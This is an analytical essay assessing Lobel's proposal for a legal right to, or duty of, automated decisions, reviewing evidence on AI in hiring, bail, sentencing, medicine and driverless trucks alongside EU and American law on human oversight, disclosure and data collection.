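In *Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by human recruiters, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. They were also far less likely to report gender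 discrimination. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

In this experiment, the AI conducted interviews better than people did, at least for entry-level jobs with many applicants. Human recruiters still read the results and decided whom to hire, so the experiment doesn't test the automated selection that Lobel's critics worry about most.

Audits of language models address that worry more directly, but their findings conflict. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues gave five models about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly varied names. The models generally scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than white men. The researchers estimated that these gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that seemed fair in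 simple tests became biased when the instructions included realistic details about the employer. The bias favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

Neither audit tested whether recruiters would be fairer. As a rough baseline, employers in Kline's experiment with fictitious applications contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. That is similar to the gaps An and colleagues estimated, although a model's score and an employer's phone call are different outcomes. On this evidence, replacing recruiters with a language model could reduce discrimination, leave it unchanged or reverse its direction, depending on the model and its instructions, so an employer would have to test its own system.

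### Courts

Lobel's boldest empirical claim is about COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She acknowledges the dispute over its biases but says "the empirical evidence demonstrates" that shifting to such tools reduces overall racial bias.

The best-known evidence on COMPAS is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of its scores in a Florida county. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Lobel could fairly object that the analysis didn't compare this disparity with the judges' own. For the same reason, the Florida data can't show that COMPAS is less biased than judges.

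Her claim is supported mainly by a simulation of a different program. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of arrests in New York City, where judges decide whom to release before trial. They calculated what would have happened if judges had released defendants in order of predicted risk. Crime by released defendants, including failure to appear in court, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

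These figures are estimates of what could be achieved if people always followed a good algorithm. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores, which the state had introduced to help them sentence people for nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but neither reoffending nor imprisonment fell detectably. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the system rated as high risk. Judges may have ignored the score because they considered young people less blameworthy, which is a disagreement about punishment and not a mistake in prediction.

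In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Decisions can therefore be unequal even when the tool recommends equal treatment. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk score in only some cases. They reported in 2025 that the scores did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. Kleinberg's result can still hold, because his algorithm learned from a large set of local records, while the Wisconsin tool is a simple points system. The benefits therefore depend on the tool. The disappointing results in Virginia and Kentucky count against Lobel's claim even if the judges are to blame, because her claim is about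 what happens when courts shift to these tools, as courts in both states did.

Testing language models on legal judgments raises a different problem, because often no later outcome shows whether a judgment was right. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a lecture that Eric Posner, a law professor there, gave in April 2026. In one of his experiments, human judges and AI decided a war crimes case in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. The difference influenced the judges somewhat, while the AI ignored it and followed the law. In another, they had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

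In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found the same rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. Asking them to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid. The models were also much more consistent than people.

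In Posner's experiments, the models did better on Lobel's measures of accuracy and consistency. Whether they would be better judges depends on whether sympathy for a defendant is a source of error or part of doing justice. Posner leans toward seeing it as part of justice, and notes that law students apply rules as rigidly as AI does, yet few people would want them as judges. He also objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Lobel has a good answer, because Posner himself says that judges' published reasons often differ from how they decide.

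## What should the law require when AI performs better?

Lobel proposes an automation right that would let people demand an automated decision where AI outperforms humans. A hospital, employer or public agency would then have to provide one. In her 2023 article, she goes further and calls for a ban on "humans entering the loop" where they would introduce error and bias.

A right to ask for AI gives a patient another option while letting her still choose a doctor. A duty to automate makes AI the standard service. A human-out-of-the-loop rule takes the choice away from both patient and doctor, so a program's better average performance isn't enough to justify it. Its advocates also have to show that human overrides make results worse, and justify denying a human decision to people who would knowingly accept less accuracy. Lobel doesn't say who could sue whom, or what a court would order.

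Several laws already mandated automation in 2024, when Lobel wrote that none existed. In 2008 Congress required railroads to equip many main lines with systems that stop a train if its engineer misses a signal. In April 2024 NHTSA ordered carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars by September 2029. Pennsylvania and other states have computers seal eligible criminal records without an application, a reform Lobel recommends. These laws help her case because they show that governments will require automation when the benefit is clear. But the train and car rules add a machine to assist a human operator, the record-sealing laws apply fixed criteria, and none of them bars a person from deciding a disputed case.

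### Where a duty could come from

Lobel suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require an AI system once it proves safer for travelers or patients. She recognizes *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) as an obstacle. The Supreme Court held in that case that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle a question of great economic and political importance, and whether to automate an industry might be such a question. The FDA also decides which devices companies may sell but doesn't require doctors to use them.

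Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, could create a duty to use AI without new legislation. Courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and Lobel expects "state of the art" safety increasingly to mean automation. In the well-known *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them. But courts judge doctors largely by their profession's customary practice, so a hospital might not be liable until most others had adopted the program. A patient would also have to prove that the program would have made a difference. This is unusually easy with scans, because an expert can run the stored image through the program.

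Anti-discrimination law is a third source. Lobel cites the Supreme Court's reading of Title VII, the main American statute against job discrimination, as requiring employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". She argues that if employers now have better tools for removing such barriers, they need to use them. The statute itself offers firmer support, because applicants who show that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes their group can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves them mostly to private plaintiffs and the states.

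For public agencies, Lobel relies on a constitutional duty of good government. She and Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance* that agencies should automate when doing so is more efficient and achieves public goals better. The article was still forthcoming when Lobel summarized it in December 2024, and her summary doesn't explain how a court would enforce the duty. Coglianese's work with Alicia Lai is more cautious. *Assessing Automated Administration* starts from the documented errors and biases of human officials, but elsewhere the two advise agencies to decide on automation "on a case-by-case basis", according to the Association of American Law Schools. The idea has also been discussed in the Netherlands, where Johan Wolswinkel considers a possible right to algorithmic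 decision-making in an essay for a government-commissioned collection on the constitution, according to AlgoSoc's *Good administration in a digital environment* (2024).

Good government can also be a reason not to automate. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies owe their authority to their expertise and nimbleness, and give up both when they automate. They don't want to deny agencies modern technology, but they point to a record of "bizarre and unintelligible outcomes" in benefits and travel cases. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of disabled people, partly because of errors in how it handled their conditions. The Center for Progressive Reform lists similar problems in Idaho, Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin. These cases show how often officials have wrongly believed a system was better, but they don't refute a duty to use systems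 that actually are.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it.

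That text remains in force, but it may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws to cut businesses' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would bring the law closer to Lobel's approach. National governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text had to wait for the European Parliament.

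Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard a result, reverse it or stop the system. This requirement is weaker than requiring a person to make each decision, but it is incompatible with a ban on overrides. The oversight duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

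Lobel's complaint that the Act ignores the risks of not using AI is largely right but too sweeping. The final text describes AI's benefits in its preamble and requires member states to set up sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision. The Commission must also weigh a type of system's likely benefits before adding it to the high-risk list. But nothing in the Act requires a regulator to compare a system with the people it would replace, or to count the harm of leaving it unused. Similarly, Article 14 requires safeguards against overseers who trust a system too much but mentions none against overseers who wrongly overrule it.

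### American policy since 2025

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but to keep tests, human oversight and appeals for its most consequential uses. An agency may waive one of these safeguards if the safeguard would increase overall risk, which is the kind of comparative test Lobel wants. California's privacy regulator adopted rules that, from 2027, give people notice of many significant automated decisions and often a way to opt out. But in October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers.

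Federal officials have also used AI to remove regulations. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes attempts to undo large numbers of rules with "barely any human oversight". The Department of Government Efficiency proposed using AI to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment. Its plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal. Another Notice & Comment essay argues that this would abdicate the agency's duty to deliberate and explain. Lobel's approach would support such a plan only if someone first showed that the software judges regulations better than officials do. The plan also shows that human reviewers may have too little time to think.

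### Driverless trucks

In 2023 California legislators passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks. Supporters said it would improve safety and protect the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. Lobel approves of the vetoes and writes that Newsom pointed to evidence that driverless trucks improve safety. But in his 2023 veto message, Newsom mainly argued that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate the trucks. In the passage Lobel quotes from his 2024 message, he says that worker protection and innovation need not conflict.

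Driverless trucks stayed off California's roads after the vetoes because the department's own rules barred them. The department began to change those rules in April 2025 by proposing staged permits and extensive testing. Texas was more permissive, and that spring the company Aurora started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it maintained that the truck didn't need one.

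The truck bills illustrate why Lobel keeps jobs out of the comparison. Job losses, however serious, are not evidence about crashes, and a law that protects drivers' jobs by keeping safer trucks off the road exposes other road users to more crashes. She would help drivers through retraining, taxation and social welfare instead. Her approach is a sound way to judge safety but a weaker guide to timing, because drivers lose their wages when the trucks arrive and may wait years for help. A legislature could accept that the trucks are safer and still make permits conditional on a fund for drivers.

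### Autopilot

Lobel's main precedent for keeping humans out of the loop is aviation. At high cruising altitudes, the usual vertical gap between aircraft was once 2,000 feet. Under Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums, it is 1,000 feet if the aircraft have sufficiently accurate instruments and fly on autopilot. Lobel concludes that pilots "give up controls in riskier proximities", and that regulators, pilots and passengers have accepted automation where the stakes are highest.

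The rule does show that regulators will require a machine for a task it performs more precisely than a person. But holding an altitude is a narrow task, and pilots stay on board to take over. American guidance lets them disengage the autopilot in turbulence, and if the equipment fails, they tell air traffic control, which restores the wider gap. Lobel also claims that autopilot is the gold standard in harsh weather, which is only partly right. Crews use automatic landing in the thickest fog but must land by hand when crosswinds exceed the system's limits. The aviation rules therefore support requiring automation in the conditions it has been tested for, with a person ready to take over in others.

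The use of autopilot is weak evidence of public consent. Lobel cites initial evidence that most passengers are not fully aware of how much pilots use it, and people can't have agreed to something they don't know about.

### A duty to collect data

Privacy laws usually require data minimization, which means collecting only the personal information a purpose requires. Lobel wants to add data maximization, a right to be included in complete data sets and a duty to collect them. Medical researchers long left women and minorities out of clinical trials, so programs trained on the results may serve them badly. Cities that find potholes through a phone app will repair more streets where more people have the app. Hiding information can also backfire. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent out fictitious job applications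 before and after such laws took effect, and found that the gap in callbacks between white and Black applicants grew.

Lobel describes the GDPR as an opt-in system based on agreements with users, but consent is only one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. The AI Act also lets developers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. In October 2026 the governments' position on the Digital Omnibus went further by allowing some use of sensitive data to train AI. Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in its statement *KI*, had already attacked a leaked draft as "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies. Permission to use more data differs from what Lobel proposes, because a company could train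 on billions of posts and still have almost no records of the people whom earlier researchers left out.

The privacy objection is strongest against a duty to build complete data sets because, unlike a right to be included, it doesn't leave each person free to decline. Someone who avoids an official database may fear the police or an abusive relative, and nobody can undo a leak. Lobel imagines that with democratic trust, surveillance cameras could become "a friendly eye in the sky", but data outlast the government that collected them. She also treats complete data and representative data as the same thing. An auditor can measure a program's error rate for a minority group from a well-chosen sample of a few thousand people, without a record of everyone. In a short 2024 statement of her argument, Lobel lists the protection of rights, including privacy, among the things to compare, but doesn't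 say how much weight it should have.

### Being told that it is a machine

The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Lobel's *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?* argues that there is no broad, principled need for such disclosure. People defend it for reasons including dignity, control, trust and authenticity, and she thinks the answer should depend on which of these applies. Labeling a faked campaign video prevents deception, but a doctor may ignore accurate medical advice if it is labeled as AI, as in the X-ray experiment described earlier. A later paper, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, supports her concern. It found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less, because others see it as a departure from normal human practice.

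Disclosure can be right even when it lowers trust. People may have a reason to care whether AI was used, and withholding that fact so that they will comply treats them as obstacles. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* reports law professor Jacob Noti-Victor's view that consumers "deserve to know" AI's role in a creative work so that they can choose. His article, *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, concerns art and entertainment, but the argument is at least as strong for a loan or a diagnosis. Lobel's proposal also depends on disclosure, because people can't demand that a machine decide unless they know a person is deciding. A regulator could meet much of her concern by requiring the disclosure to include the error rates of both the system and the people it replaces.

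### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

Keeping people out of the loop makes sense only if they make the results worse. The best summary of the older evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People with AI outperformed people without it, so keeping a human in the loop can improve on current practice and still produce worse results than the AI would alone.

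Newer studies show that physicians can underuse good AI advice and also accept bad advice. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in late 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model barely raised their scores, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it. In a 2025 study by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, physicians in Pakistan who received AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received only correct advice. Banning overrides would prevent the underuse, but it would also let every bad recommendation stand.

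Some people make better decisions than an algorithm. In the Wisconsin bail study described earlier, replacing judges with the risk score would have made decisions worse. In a 2023 study of bail, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A court could therefore track each judge's overrides and restrict only the judges whose overrides do harm.

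*The Equality Machine* suggests that a hybrid of people and machines may be best. Bugga and Price call this "a wonderful goal, but often illusory". A biased doctor can overrule an unbiased recommendation, and a careful one can defer to a machine when her own judgment would have helped. They ask for better-designed interaction between doctor and machine rather than the doctor's removal. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, which used such a design, AI determined how many radiologists read each scan.

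### Other reasons to keep a person

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whose *Humans in the Loop* (2023) Lobel cites, also doubt that adding a person reliably improves decisions. But they list several roles for that person besides correcting errors, such as keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and helping users deal with the machine. Lawmakers may also want to preserve a job, which Crootof and her colleagues call the "warm body" role. They want laws to state which role the person has and to provide the time, training and authority it requires. The truck bills combined two roles, since an operator might prevent crashes and would certainly keep a job, and evidence about crashes is relevant only to the first.

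Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against a right to a human decision in 2020. Coglianese summarizes his argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq doubts that human decisions are generally more accurate or easier to understand, and he notes that officials make many decisions, such as stopping someone on the street, without giving formal reasons. Machine decisions may even protect dignity better, because a welfare applicant can find it more humiliating to have their failings judged by a hurried stranger than by a computer. Huq concludes that people are owed better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. Coglianese agrees and thinks the public may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute, but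 this may be because heavier users have both more disputes and more reason to come back.

A right to a better decision is easier to defend than Lobel's ban. It holds decisions by people and machines to the same standard, and Huq wants the better decision to include due process, privacy and equality. He also accepts that machines may be unsuited to fundamental choices about values. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese warns that even a responsibly automated government could lack human empathy.

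Some critics think an official must personally work out the reasons for a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) asks whether thinking is a duty that officials can't delegate, now that generative AI can supply plausible justifications for overworked decision-makers to rubber-stamp. This objection is persuasive for an asylum hearing, where the official has to weigh someone's story, but it has little force when a computer seals an old conviction under fixed rules.

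### Who decides that the machine is better?

Lobel proposes that agencies approve and monitor systems, using testbeds, sandboxes and rewards for outsiders who find bias. She admits that this would require "standardization and openness in a way that does not exist today". For now, the company selling a system often holds the data needed to judge it, and a legal duty to buy the best system would give that company even more reason to present the data favorably. Approval would also have to be limited to a specific version and use, since a good result in one hospital or city doesn't guarantee the same elsewhere.

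A ban on human decisions would also end the comparison that justified it, because nobody would know how well people currently perform. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for human decision and compare the results. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and people err in 10% of them and the machine in 6%. Full automation would prevent 4,000 errors. If the agency kept 2,000 claims for people, 80 of those errors would still occur, but it could measure the human error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. A strict right to automation would rule out even this small sample, because the 2,000 claimants could demand that the machine decide their claims.

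Conditions also change after a mandate. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the program was raising false alarms. Human skills can decline too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop.

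A workable mandate to use an AI system would expire unless the system passed a new test, and it would fund enough practice to keep people able to do the work without the system. The mandate could bar a doctor from overruling the system in a single case on a hunch, but someone at the hospital would still need the authority to switch it off.
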